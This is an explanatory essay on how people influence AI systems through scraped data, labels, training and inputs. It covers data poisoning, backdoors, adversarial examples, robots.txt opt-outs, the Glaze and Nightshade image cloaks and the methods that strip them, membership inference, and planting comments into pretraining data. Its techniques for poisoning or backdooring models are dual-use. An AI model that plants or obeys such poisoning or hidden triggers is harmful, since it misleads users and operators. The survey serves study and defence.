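# How a person can influence an AI system: scraped data, labelling, training, feedback and inputs at the time of use

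## Five ways a person's data or actions reach an AI system

Most AI systems in use today learn their behaviour from data rather than follow rules written by programmers. People supply nearly all of that data, most of them without intending to. For example, someone posts a drawing online, and a company's software copies it along with many others. Another person earns a little money by marking which photographs contain a bicycle. A third asks a chatbot a question and clicks the thumbs-down button. None of these people works for the company that built the system, but each can have some effect on how it behaves.

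Computer-security researchers have studied this kind of influence since the mid-2000s, mostly as a threat. A smaller group, writing largely since 2020, treats it as something people might want to use to protect themselves from a system or to put pressure on its operator, the organisation that builds or runs the system. Both groups study the same few entry points, which are places where a person's data or actions can change an AI system or its output.

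### From web crawl to chatbot

The training of InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI introduced in 2022 shortly before ChatGPT, shows where a person's data or actions can enter an AI system. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a catalogue of attacks on AI for the US standards agency NIST, uses InstructGPT as an example of how developers train such a model.

Training a language model starts with a large amount of low-quality raw text from the internet. Programs called crawlers collect it by following links from page to page and copying what they find, which is called scraping. During pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns from this text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the token the model is trying to predict. The resulting base model can continue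 almost any passage, but it has also picked up tendencies from the web that its developer may not want.

To build a model that answers questions, OpenAI had people write a small number of high-quality ideal responses, then trained the base model further on them. Training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples is called fine-tuning. People then compared answers and recorded which they liked better. OpenAI used these records, called preference data, to train a second model, the reward model, to predict what people would prefer. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the language model wrote answers to prompts, the reward model scored them, and training made the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers. One rater's judgement can influence the language model well beyond the answers they compared, because the reward model generalises from it to answers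 that no person ever reads.

After deployment, the trained model is run on an input to get an output. This is called inference, and it does not change the model. Operators usually put standing instructions before the user's question, and many systems also use retrieval, which means that they fetch web pages or documents for the model to read when it answers. Vassilev and colleagues trace many weaknesses of these systems to instructions and data reaching the model through the same channel, so a sentence in a fetched page can act as an instruction.

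Operators may also collect users' ratings and conversations and train the next version on them. Some systems update between versions. A spam filter, for instance, may learn online, adjusting as new examples arrive.

*SoK* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016), an early survey of security in machine learning, describes a model as a function of an input, *x*, and a long list of adjustable numbers, θ, called parameters. Training looks for the θ that gives the smallest average error over the training examples. Inference holds θ fixed and computes an output for a new *x*. An outsider can therefore influence either θ, through the training examples, or *x*. *Addressing Privacy Threats from Machine Learning* (2021), a paper about resisting surveillance, draws the same distinction. One of its examples is a shop whose clothes trigger automatic number-plate readers and so fill their records with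 junk.

A change to the model's parameters θ affects everyone who uses the model and lasts until the operator retrains it, while a change to the input *x* affects one output, or several if several questions fetch the same page. But θ is harder to change, because training averages over *n* examples and each has a weight of 1/*n*, which is tiny for a scrape of the web. A person can have more influence on a rare subject, where a handful of examples has few others to outweigh it. Papernot and colleagues point out that a model can score very well overall and still be far off on rare inputs, so a high average score can hide this influence.

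### The entry points and their techniques

In *Technologies of Resistance to AI*, Agnew, McKee and colleagues (2023) set out five "defense surfaces". These are in effect the points where a person's data or actions enter an AI system, listed from that person's perspective. The researchers argue that people subject to AI need ways to resist it that don't require the operator's consent. All eight gave their affiliation as Google DeepMind, which itself operates AI systems.

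On their list, a person may have data scraped into a training or test set, or create such a set as a crowdworker, someone paid to do small online tasks. A person may also train the model as a practitioner, or interact as a user with a system that learns continually or by reinforcement. Finally, a person may be "inferred on", as when a camera system matches their face or a program reads their job application.

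A person can influence a model through scraped data by poisoning it, which means adding or altering training data so that the trained model behaves differently. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early case from 2008, in which Nelson and colleagues wrote spam containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A spam filter trained on these messages began to flag legitimate mail. Routine accuracy checks usually detect this kind of poisoning because it lowers a model's overall accuracy. Targeted poisoning, which changes the output for only a few chosen inputs, is much harder to detect.

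Agnew and colleagues name the backdoor as a method for people who train models. A backdoor is behaviour trained into a model that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In 2017 Gu and colleagues added a small patch to some of an image classifier's training pictures and relabelled those pictures as a class they chose. The classifier learned to connect the patch with that class, and then misread any picture that carried the patch. The attacker has to act twice, first on the training data to plant the association and later on an input to trigger it. The attacker need not be the trainer. A labeller could plant a backdoor, and so could the owner of a scraped website, in which case the backdoor is a form of poisoning.

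Their technique for interaction is the adversarial example, an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it but a person does not. The standard case is an altered stop sign that a vision system classifies as a speed-limit sign. This technique is an odd match for a system that learns. In the study they cite, by Huang and colleagues in 2017, altered inputs make an already trained agent play badly but don't change its parameters. Papernot and colleagues describe a closer match, in which a person submits crafted inputs to a running system and the model gradually changes as it learns from them.

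"Crafted inputs" are also roughly the option that Agnew and colleagues give people on whom a model is used. The term includes adversarial examples, such as a portrait altered to defeat face recognition, and wording chosen to change how a text model classifies or ranks a passage.

Agnew and colleagues give no technique for crowdwork and call it understudied, along with human interaction in reinforcement and continual learning. One candidate from the security literature is label flipping, which means giving training examples the wrong labels. Vassilev and colleagues caution that it may take a large percentage of bad examples to degrade a whole model this way.

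The table pairs each of the five entry points with the nearest capability in NIST's scheme. The match is approximate because the two lists classify different things.

| Entry point | What the person can change | Technique in Agnew and colleagues | Nearest capability in Vassilev and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scraped into a training set | Parameters, through examples | Poisoning | Training data control, often without control of labels |
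| Labelling for pay | Parameters, through labels and ratings | None named | Training data control, labels included |
| Training or modifying a model | Parameters, directly | Backdoors | Model control or source code control |
| Interacting with a system that learns | The input now, parameters later | Adversarial examples | Query access, plus training data control if the operator trains on the interactions |
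| Having a model run on oneself or one's writing | The input | Crafted inputs | Testing data control, or resource control for fetched pages |

Agnew and colleagues describe a defence along four dimensions, including the entry point and the type of data (images, text, audio, clicks, location, medical or financial records). They found much research on avoiding classification by image models but none for text or audio. Vassilev and colleagues, who covered attacks rather than protective tools, report evasion of text models and attacks on audio systems too. The gap may therefore be due more to a lack of tools built for the public than to technical limits.

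Another dimension is the person's capabilities. Most of the techniques require understanding current research and writing a fair amount of code, although a few defences against face recognition come as ordinary apps. The last dimension is the outcome the person wants, which Agnew and colleagues consider the greatest limitation of existing tools. Researchers have concentrated on making people invisible or incomprehensible to models, but many people would rather correct a model and keep using it. For example, trans people may want their former names removed from a dataset, and a community may want a say in how others use a model of its language.

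### Other ways to divide the ground

Security taxonomies sort the same acts by when they happen and how much access they require. Papernot and colleagues separate attacks during training from those during inference, and attackers with inside information about the model (white-box) from those who can only probe it from outside (black-box). Vassilev and colleagues keep both distinctions and also sort by the attacker's goal, which may be to make a system unavailable, force wrong outputs or extract private information. For generative systems, which produce text or images, the goal may also be to get around the operator's restrictions.

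They write for the people who design, deploy and govern AI systems, and the grouping suits those readers. A crowdworker who enters wrong labels and a stranger who buys web domains listed in a public dataset and replaces their contents both have "training data control". An operator deciding how to screen data can reasonably consider the two together, but the two people are in quite different positions. The crowdworker can lose a job over it, while the stranger mainly needs money to buy the domains.

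The security view covers what the person knows about the model, which the five entry points do not. Apart from practitioners, almost everyone at an entry point works black-box, meaning without knowledge of the model's internals. Experiments that assume full knowledge of the model test the worst case, so they tend to overstate what an ordinary person could do.

*Data Leverage* (Vincent, Li and colleagues, 2020) starts from the fact that technology companies depend on the public's data, and distinguishes three things people can do with that data: withhold or delete it (a data strike), give it to a competitor, or corrupt it (poisoning). The simplest poisoning needs no technical skill. For example, someone who hates pop music might leave a pop playlist running in an empty room to mislead a recommender system. More sophisticated poisoning may require knowledge of machine learning, and Vincent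 and colleagues think researchers and technologists are best placed to carry it out.

NIST does not list withholding data as an attack. It does include deletion, but as a remedy called "machine unlearning", in which an operator removes a person's records from a trained model on request. The framework of Vincent and colleagues is less useful at inference, because withholding data doesn't stop a model from being used on someone. They mention a tool that alters a person's own photographs to protect against face recognition, but mostly as something people might adapt for poisoning.

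Many ways of influencing an AI system don't involve its data. In *Building, Shifting, & Employing Power*, DeVrio, Eslami and Holstein (2024) collected 96 documented cases of people responding to harm from algorithms. They sorted the responses by whether people were protecting themselves, pressuring those in control or building up strength for later. Their nine types include depriving a system and confusing it, but also lawsuits, complaints and publicity, which sometimes work. For example, Twitter users who tested and publicised racial bias in the site's image cropping got the company to change how it used the algorithm.

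### One altered image, two descriptions

Cloaking means altering one's own image before publishing it so that models learn or recognise the wrong thing. Mignon Zakuga, who paints book covers and video game art, lost several would-be clients from her waiting list over a year to AI-generated images, which often resembled her style, according to Scientific American's *Artists Are Slipping Anti-AI ‘Poison’ into Their Art. Here’s How It Works*. She now runs each new picture through two University of Chicago programs, Nightshade and then Glaze, before she uploads it.

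An image generator places related concepts close together in a kind of internal map. Glaze and Nightshade both adjust pixels so that a picture looks nearly the same to a person but lands in the wrong part of the map. With Glaze, a bubbly cartoon style may register as something closer to Picasso's cubism. Nightshade changes what the model takes the picture's subject to be. According to Scientific American, it takes a few hundred treated images to teach a model that a cat is a dog.

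By NIST's definitions, Zakuga is carrying out data poisoning, because she controls a few training examples and has modified them so that the model will get something wrong. *Nightshade* (2023), the paper behind the program, also describes its technique as "prompt-specific poison attacks". Its conclusion expresses the hope that such tools will encourage model trainers to negotiate licences for their data.

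80 Level's *OpenAI Describes Artists' Use of Glaze & Nightshade as "Abuse"*, citing MIT Technology Review, quotes an OpenAI spokesperson who said the company was working to make its systems "more robust against this type of abuse". The spokesperson would not discuss poisoning directly. 80 Level took the remark as a sign that the tools work, but it is weak evidence because a company may also object to an attack that fails.

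Agnew and colleagues count Glaze as a success because artists can protect new work at once and need nobody's cooperation. The pixels are the same on either account, but the starting point differs. An operator who expects to scrape unaltered images will see the altered picture as the intrusion, while Zakuga saw the scraping itself as the intrusion.

Researchers in the field have mostly shared the operator's starting point. In *Adversarial for Good?*, Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) read the broader impact statements that adversarial machine learning researchers attached to their papers at NeurIPS 2020, a leading AI conference. Most of the researchers assumed that robustness is desirable whatever the system does, and that attackers are bad and defenders are good. In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) had already used the case of face recognition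 to show that defences against attack can also help to suppress dissent and keep outsiders from investigating a system.

Glaze mainly spoils attempts to copy one artist, while Nightshade, if enough people use it, changes what a model draws for anybody who asks for a cat. ABC News' *Artists are taking things into their own hands to protect their work* describes Nightshade as the more "offensive" of the two. Vincent and colleagues think that whether poisoning counts as dissidence or sabotage depends on the society and the case. Neither program protects a picture that a crawler has already copied.

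## Keeping published work out of training data

A person who wants to limit scraping can first check whether datasets already contain their work, and then refuse further collection. They can also alter new work before publishing it, as Zakuga does with pictures, and ask operators to delete any of their work already held. If crawlers have copied 300 of the 500 images on an illustrator's website, most of these steps do more to protect the remaining 200 than the 300 already copied.

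### Finding out what is already in a dataset

The best evidence that a work may have been used for training is the dataset itself, where it is public. Anyone can look up a web address in the index of Common Crawl, a non-profit whose archive of the web often ends up in training sets. In 2022 the company Spawning launched Have I Been Trained?, a site where artists could search for their pictures in LAION-5B, a public list of more than five billion image links and captions. The Atlantic has published similar search tools for collections of pirated books. A match shows that someone collected the work, but not that a particular model trained on it, because developers filter these collections before they use them.

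A site's owner can also check the server logs to see which crawlers visited under their own names and which files they downloaded. A crawler that identifies itself as an ordinary browser is much harder to spot.

Most operators don't publish a dataset that people can search for their work. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and the European Commission's 2025 template asks them to name the most heavily scraped web domains. That list will probably include a large newspaper's site but may leave out a small portfolio site, and the summary doesn't list individual works.

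The remaining option is to test the model. Membership inference is a statistical test of whether a model's training set contained a particular item. *Pop Quiz Attack* (2026) explains that it relies on models often producing different results for training examples than for new ones. Models tend to assign training examples higher confidence or, for text, lower perplexity, meaning they predict the next token better. This difference is faint in large language models because their training sets are enormous and the texts inside and outside them are very similar.

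Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, measured how well a test can detect whether a particular item was in a model's training data. They used LiRA, one of the strongest known tests, which requires training many reference models, some with the item in their data and some without. The tester then checks which group's error on the item is closer to the target model's. They tested language models with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, and trained the reference models on more than 20 billion tokens of web text. The test beat chance, but in practical settings its AUC stayed below 0.7.

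AUC is a score on which 0.5 means no better than chance and 1.0 means perfect separation. At 0.7, the test ranks a random training item above a random outside item seven times in ten. Suppose the illustrator had a test that good for images, a model had trained on all 300 of her copied pictures, and she set the test to wrongly flag one in five of the other 200. If the scores for the two groups form bell curves of equal width, the test flags about 46% of the 300. It correctly flags 138 pictures, misses 162 that the model trained on, and wrongly flags 40. These figures may not carry over exactly to larger models, which memorise more, but hardly anyone outside a big laboratory could afford to train the reference models.

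*The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) describes a test that needs fewer resources. It gives the model the beginning of a text and counts how many short word sequences from the real continuation appear in the model's output. A writer could do this with only access to a chatbot.

False positives matter most to someone who wants to accuse an operator of training on their work. In 2024 Zhang, Das, Kamath and Tramèr argued that ordinary membership inference cannot prove that a model trained on a person's data. Measuring how often the test wrongly flags a work would require a copy of the same model trained without that work, which only the operator could make. They accepted two other kinds of proof. The first is getting the model to reproduce the work. For the second, an author picks one random string out of, say, 1,000 and hides it in the text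 before publishing. If a model later predicts that string better than the 999 unused ones, that is evidence it trained on the text, because a model that had not would have only a one in 1,000 chance of doing so. The second method doesn't work for text that is already online without such a string.

### Refusing collection

Robots.txt is a small file where a site's owner states which crawlers may fetch which pages, though compliance is voluntary. The owner can disallow all crawlers, which would also turn away search engines, or name them one by one. AI companies now run several crawlers each. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes crawlers that gather training data (such as OpenAI's GPTBot), crawlers that index pages for AI search (OAI-SearchBot) and crawlers that fetch a page because a user has asked about it (ChatGPT-User). An artist who only wants to stay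 out of training data can disallow GPTBot and still appear in ChatGPT's search results.

To see which AI crawlers comply with robots.txt, Liu and colleagues set up two websites that disallowed them and logged every visit from September 2024 to March 2025. Nine visited unprompted, and seven of those complied, including the training crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl. ByteDance's Bytespider fetched the robots.txt file but ignored it, and ChatGPT-User visited once without fetching it. Yet 77% of the artists in the same study who had never heard of robots.txt doubted that AI companies would respect it.

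Crawlers that act for a user did much worse. When the researchers asked chatbots to visit the two sites, the built-in fetchers of ChatGPT and Meta followed the file. But of 23 crawlers run by third-party ChatGPT apps, only one properly fetched the file and followed it, and 20 never requested it.

Since then, some large operators have changed their position on user requests. According to PPC Land (2026), OpenAI removed the promise that ChatGPT-User would comply with robots.txt from its documentation in December 2025. It now says that "robots.txt rules may not apply" to that agent because a user initiates the visit. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, while Anthropic says that all three of its bots comply. TollBit, a company that sells content licensing and bot monitoring, reported that in the first half of 2026 about 15% of identified AI page fetchers reached pages that European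 sites had disallowed. ChatGPT-User, Bytespider and Youbot each did so on nearly half of the European sites that named them.

TollBit has a commercial interest in these numbers, and it counts every request to a disallowed page as a violation, whatever the operator has promised. Its figures also concern page fetchers, so they say little about training. A fetched page normally goes into one answer. It could still reach a training set later if the operator trains on its chat logs, as Liu and colleagues point out. (Users can often switch off training on their own chats, but the owner of a fetched page has no such setting.)

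The bigger weakness of robots.txt for individuals is that few of them use it. Of the 203 artists Liu and colleagues surveyed, 59% had never heard of it. The team recruited through artists' networks, so the sample may lean towards people who already worry about AI. They also examined 1,182 artists' websites, more than 78% of which used one of eight hosting services. Of these services, only Wix's paid plan let customers edit the file, and none of the sampled artists on that plan had done so. Squarespace had a single button that disallowed ten AI crawlers, and 49 of its 293 artists had used it. Carbonmade disallowed GPTBot and Common Crawl's crawler by default.

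Large sites are more likely to block AI crawlers through robots.txt, but only a minority do. AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026) checked the 10,000 most popular websites in November 2026 and could read the file on 6,368. Of these, 16.8% blocked GPTBot and 6.7% blocked OAI-SearchBot. AnswerIndex had first published 25.2% for GPTBot because it counted sites whose servers denied access to the file as blocking the crawler. Under the robots.txt standard, a compliant crawler treats such a site as having no restrictions, so an owner who locks down a whole server, including robots.txt, can accidentally permit crawling.

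Liu and colleagues counted 484 popular sites that dropped their restrictions on GPTBot between August 2023 and October 2024. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI.

#### Newer signals

Robots.txt was made to control crawlers' visits, and it is a clumsy way to state how a file may be used afterwards. Several newer signals are meant to do this. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for more than a fifth of all domains, has added a line to robots.txt that states separate preferences for search, AI input and AI training (*AI Crawler Access for AEO and GEO*, 2026). Google and Apple each recognise a name in the file (Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended) that belongs to no crawler. Disallowing that name opts a site out of the company's AI training but leaves it in the search index.

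Few sites use the other opt-out signals. In October 2024 Liu and colleagues found that 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites used the "noai" tag, which the art site DeviantArt proposed. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals* found that only 4% of 194 publishers that block GPTBot also had a TDMRep file, a format meant for EU copyright law. Operators have little reason to read signals that so few sites send, which gives publishers little reason to adopt them. One newer signal may do better. Search Engine World (2026) reported in November that OpenAI plans to support a training opt-out addressed to all participating companies, but until it does, a site still has to name GPTBot to opt out of OpenAI's training.

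All of these signals except image metadata are set for a particular website, so they don't affect copies elsewhere. If a fan reposts an illustration on a social network, the network's robots.txt applies instead of the illustrator's. Metadata inside the image file can stay with a copy, but many platforms remove it on upload.

#### Blocking, logins and legal reservations

A server can also refuse to send a page to a crawler. Liu and colleagues found that at least 14% of the 10,000 most popular sites blocked two of Anthropic's crawlers in October 2024, and almost none of those sites had named the same crawlers in robots.txt. Blocking works even on crawlers that ignore requests not to crawl, provided the server can recognise them, but many servers can't. DataDome, which sells bot protection, sent ten kinds of automated visitor to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% of the sites let all ten through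 (Rijo, 2026, *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds*).

Small sites mostly depend on their delivery network to keep training crawlers out. Cloudflare gave all its customers, including those on the free plan, separate switches for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents acting for a user (*Your site, your rules*, 2026). It also announced that from 15 September 2026 it would block training crawlers and agents by default on pages with advertisements, for domains new to its service. That default doesn't cover a portfolio without advertisements, so its owner has to turn on blocking themselves.

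The switch could make a site harder to find through Google. Googlebot collects pages for both search and training, and according to PPC Land, Cloudflare planned to block it, along with Apple's and Microsoft's crawlers, for customers who choose to block training. An illustrator who finds clients through Google might do better to leave the switch off and disallow the training crawlers by name in robots.txt, adding Google-Extended to the list. This may still reduce traffic. PPC Land cites a study from Rutgers and Wharton in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers through robots.txt lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A portfolio site may fare differently, since people rarely ask a chatbot to summarise one.

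Putting work behind a login keeps out ordinary crawlers more reliably than any signal, but it also keeps potential clients from seeing the work. A compromise is to show small, low-resolution versions in public. Liu and colleagues found that artists commonly did this or posted less, and that some had moved from Instagram to Cara, a platform they thought protected them better.

Licences and terms of use can forbid training, but they don't stop a crawler, and they matter only if someone later enforces them. Article 4 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive allows text and data mining unless the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" the work in a machine-readable way. The software vendor Thunderbit reports that European publishers and their lawyers have settled on robots.txt for making this reservation. A few artists in the survey by Liu and colleagues thought a refusal could serve as evidence in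 a later lawsuit.

### Altering the picture

Every way of refusing a crawler works only if the crawler complies or the server recognises it. Glaze and Nightshade are meant for pictures that get copied anyway.

The mimic whom Glaze is meant to stop usually downloads some of an artist's pictures, fine-tunes a public image generator on them and then asks for new work in that artist's style. Shan (2025), in *Protecting and Empowering Stakeholders in Today's AI Ecosystem*, the dissertation of one of the developers, sets out how Glaze interferes:

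1. The program picks a target style *T* that is unlike the artist's own.
2. It makes a temporary copy of the artwork *x* redrawn in that style. The composition stays the same.
3. It runs both pictures through a feature extractor Φ, the part of an image generator that turns a picture into a list of numbers describing it.
4. It searches for a small change to the pixels, δ, that brings the numbers for *x* + δ as close as possible to those for the redrawn copy.
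5. It limits δ with a budget *p*, using a measure called LPIPS that estimates how different two pictures look to a person.

If Ω(*x*, *T*) stands for the redrawn copy, Glaze looks for the δ that minimises

‖Φ(*x* + δ) − Φ(Ω(*x*, *T*))‖², while LPIPS(*x*, *x* + δ) stays at or below about *p*.

Because the two pictures differ only in style, the change mostly affects the features that represent style. A generator fine-tuned on such images associates the artist's name with the target style, so the mimic gets images in that style instead of the artist's.

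*Glaze* (2023) reports that, in the original tests, the protection succeeded more than 92% of the time under normal conditions and more than 85% of the time against mimics who tried countermeasures. More than a thousand artists took part in the team's surveys. Larger changes to an image protected it better, but artists were less willing to post the results because the changes became visible. The protection also survived added noise, JPEG compression and pixel smoothing, which were the obvious ways to remove it in early 2023.

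Nightshade uses similar mathematics, but to make a model replace one concept, such as "dog", with another, such as "cat". An uncorrupted image generator first produces typical pictures of cats, called anchors. The program then slightly changes the pixels in real photographs of dogs until their features match those of an anchor. The captions still say "dog", so a model that trains on enough of these pictures learns to draw cats when someone asks for a dog.

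Most subjects appear in relatively few pictures, even in a training set of hundreds of millions, a pattern *Nightshade* calls concept sparsity. The researchers first tried simply captioning cat pictures as dogs. On the generator SDXL, 500 of these samples had no clear effect, but 1,000 had an obvious one. *Nightshade* reports that fewer than 100 optimised images could corrupt the model's output for a prompt. More are needed when the training set contains more clean pictures of the same subject.

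Adding 200 poisoned samples for "dog" also damaged the pictures generated for related prompts, and poisoning many concepts at once spoiled pictures that nobody had targeted. But the researchers trained or fine-tuned these models themselves, so they knew the poisoned images were in the data. An artist who posts treated pictures can't be sure they will have the same effect, because a company may never collect them, may filter them out, or may use a model whose features differ from those that Nightshade optimised against.

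The same Chicago group had earlier built Fawkes, which cloaks photographs of faces in much the same way.

### Attempts to strip the protection

The developers warned in the *Glaze* paper that such a system might not be future-proof, and attempts to remove its cloaks began within the year. IMPRESS, a method from late 2023, was based on the theory that a cloaked picture changes noticeably when an image generator encodes and rebuilds it. It searched for a picture that looked like the cloaked one but came out of this process nearly unchanged. The IMPRESS researchers gave the Glaze team their code before publishing, and the Glaze team responded with *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* (2023).

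*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) posed a more serious challenge. It tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, and found that the most effective ways to defeat them took little effort. One method, "noisy upscaling", adds random noise to a protected picture and then enlarges it with an ordinary image program, which removes the noise and much of the cloak. The researchers ran Glaze at its highest public setting because its developers declined to share code that would have allowed finer adjustments. According to *GLEAN* (2024), which offers its own removal method, the Glaze team responded with public statements and version 2.1, which they claimed was more resistant to this kind of attack.

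An update helps only with pictures that an artist treats afterwards. Anyone who saved the older versions can wait for a better way to remove the protection, and the artist can't get those copies back.

Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) presented LightShed at the USENIX security conference. Their method relies on the protection tools being available for anyone to download. The team ran clean pictures through the tools to produce as many protected examples as they needed, then trained a model to recognise the pattern each tool leaves behind. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), which used LightShed to study Glaze and Nightshade, describes how the model works. The model suppresses the picture's content and amplifies any regular disturbance in it, then estimates that disturbance and subtracts it from the picture. It also scores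 how likely the picture is to be protected.

LightShed detected 99.98% of images treated with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. Foerster and colleagues also showed that it works on Glaze, and found that one trained model could recognise several kinds of protection.

The best argument Nightshade's developers made for their tool was that even if trainers learned to detect poisoned pictures, it would still serve as a "do-not-train" filter, because trainers would throw those pictures out, as the artist wanted. That argument fails if trainers can also remove the poison, because they can then keep the pictures. The developers also argued that a company might find it cheaper to respect opt-outs than to run a filter on millions or billions of images. That may be true for some companies, but the cost is no obstacle to a single mimic with 30 pictures to clean.

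By 2026, a mimic hardly needed special software to remove the protection from an image. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) shows that ordinary image-editing generators can do it with a simple text prompt. Across eight case studies and six protection schemes, this worked better than earlier specialised attacks. The paper concludes that many schemes give "a false sense of security".

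Glaze is still free, and it still affects mimics who don't clean the pictures. The number of mimics who skip this step is unknown and probably shrinks as image editors improve. In a survey by Liu and colleagues, 71% of the 169 artists who had taken some action against AI used Glaze. Shan and Zhao co-wrote that study and also developed Glaze.

### Asking for removal

A person can ask a dataset's publisher or a model's operator to delete their work. Deleting work from a dataset is simple in principle. LAION-5B, for instance, contains links to pictures, not the pictures themselves, so the publisher can remove an entry, and an artist who takes the picture offline breaks the link for anyone who downloads the set later. Neither step affects copies people have already made.

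Removing a work from a trained model is harder than deleting it from a dataset, because no particular parameter holds the work. The sure method is to delete it from the training data and train again from the beginning, which for a large model costs about as much as the first training did. Operators don't do this for one person. They can cheaply leave the work out of the next model, so in practice a deletion request applies to future versions.

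Even retraining a model without the deleted text doesn't fully protect that text if the old model is still available. Wu, Pang and colleagues showed in 2025 that someone with access to a language model from before and after exact removal can compare the two and recover some of the deleted text. The old version remains available when anyone can download the model's weights.

Machine unlearning, which NIST lists as a remedy, is meant to have the effect of retraining without the expense. A common approach is to train the model a little further so that it performs badly on the chosen material and as well as before on everything else.

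After approximate unlearning, a model usually can't answer direct questions about the removed material. But *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) lists studies in which the material came back when the tester rephrased the question or translated it into another language. *KUDA* (2026) reports that the material can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. This can happen when the model is fine-tuned on unrelated material it was supposed to keep, or when it is quantized, a routine step that stores its parameters with fewer digits to make it cheaper to run. *KUDA* concludes that these unlearning methods "tend to obscure knowledge rather than remove it". *TRACE* (2026) describes an attack that reconstructs text from a model after approximate unlearning, without the original data.

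In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) suggest why models easily relearn what they were trained to forget. A model represents a text internally as a long list of numbers, which vary much more in some directions than in others. Existing unlearning methods mostly change the model along the directions of greatest variation, and a little further training easily reverses these changes. Their method changes the directions with less variation instead, and it resisted relearning substantially better on three datasets. However, the field hasn't agreed on how to test unlearning, and a position paper cited in the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the usual benchmarks "weak measures of progress".

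All of this research concerns language models, and image generators may behave differently. An operator who receives a complaint about images can also take the simpler step of refusing prompts that contain the artist's name. This blocks the most obvious requests but doesn't change the model.

### The illustrator's 500 images

The illustrator should probably start with blocking, because it takes a few minutes and covers all 500 pictures. At least one crawler has already copied 300 of them, but other companies may not have them yet. The block may stop a company that crawls her site for a new dataset next year, but it won't stop one that takes the pictures from an existing archive such as Common Crawl. Blocking helps most with the other 200, because a crawler that complies never gets them.

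She can then run Glaze on the 200 and on everything she makes from now on, and replace the 300 files on her site with treated versions. A mimic who visits next month will find only cloaked pictures and will have to clean them. Replacing the files does nothing to stop a mimic who already has the old copies. *Glaze* describes a method that imitated a style from a single original image, so 300 clean ones are far more than a mimic needs. She therefore can't protect her existing style from anyone who has the old copies, but she can still protect work that doesn't appear in the 300, such as a new character or a new way of drawing.

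Nightshade would help her less. If her 200 pictures show 20 different subjects, each subject has ten poisoned images, far fewer than worked in the experiments. She could use all 200 for one subject, but few illustrators draw the same thing that often. Other artists would have to poison the same subject too, and the pictures would have to get past both her own block and the operator's filter. The block and the poison do complement each other in one way, because crawlers that comply with her robots.txt never collect the poisoned pictures and only operators that ignore it are exposed to them.

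She can send deletion requests for the 300 pictures to any operator she can identify. At most, she can reasonably expect the operator to leave them out of the next model's training data. She will have trouble checking even that, because a membership test as good as Hayes and colleagues' would miss more than half of the pictures if the operator had kept them in.

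## Adding text to the web that models are trained on

Someone who would rather change a model than stay out of it can publish text and hope that crawlers copy it. The person might be a volunteer correcting an encyclopedia, a company praising its own cars or a government spreading propaganda. In each case the text has to reach a training set, and then it has to change the model by enough to matter. Researchers have mostly studied the second step by putting text into the training data themselves, so a striking result there doesn't mean that an outsider could reproduce it from a web browser. (Pages that a model reads at the moment it answers work differently, since they don't have to get into training at all.)

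### From a web page to a training set

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured the first step for comments that people leave on other people's websites. Their analysis, called HALFLIFE, multiplies three probabilities, each of which applies only to pages that met the condition before it:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(comment survives text extraction) × P(page passes the filters)

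The researchers took 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl collection of late 2025 and found comments on 3.4% of them. They replaced the comments in their saved copies with test text averaging 37.5 words, without posting anything on live sites, and ran the pages through software that developers of open training sets use. Text extraction, which strips out menus and other clutter, kept 71.9% of the test comments. Next, 28.8% of the pages passed rules on things like length and repetition, 40.4% of those passed a check that the text was English, and 47.1% of those passed a quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three.

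0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13%

The denominator is every crawled page in the sample, including the 96.6% with no comments. If somebody managed to comment on every page that had comments, about 134 out of 100,000 crawled pages would carry a planted comment into the training set. For a person who has already posted a comment on a page that gets crawled, the chance is about 4%, because the share of pages with comments no longer matters.

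The 0.13% figure is probably too high for an outsider, because a page that displays comments may no longer accept new ones or may hold them for a moderator. In a larger count of comment pages, Graf and colleagues found that about 23% had a form that let people post without an account. Counting only those pages would lower the figure to about 0.03%. The filters came from Dolma 3, an open training set from the Allen Institute for AI. A commercial developer's filters may be stricter or looser.

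Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is still larger than Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. The comparison is a little loose because the first figure is a share of crawled pages and the second is a share of a finished dataset. A short comment is also only a small part of its page, while a Wikipedia article is a whole document.

A comment's wording makes little difference to whether it survives filtering, because the filters accept or reject whole pages. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones. The researchers had a language model revise comments over several rounds and told it which had got through, but the survival rate did not rise significantly.

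Buying advertisements does not work as a way to add text to training data, even though anyone can pay to put text on thousands of sites at once. Common Crawl saves a page before its scripts run, when the auctions that fill its advertising slots have not yet taken place. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million slots. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a full browser, most of the slots were filled, but usually with a frame from another site, whose contents the browser keeps separate from the page. About 6% of the slots contained readable text, but it was all Google's automatic topic suggestions and stray bits of code, not text from advertisers.

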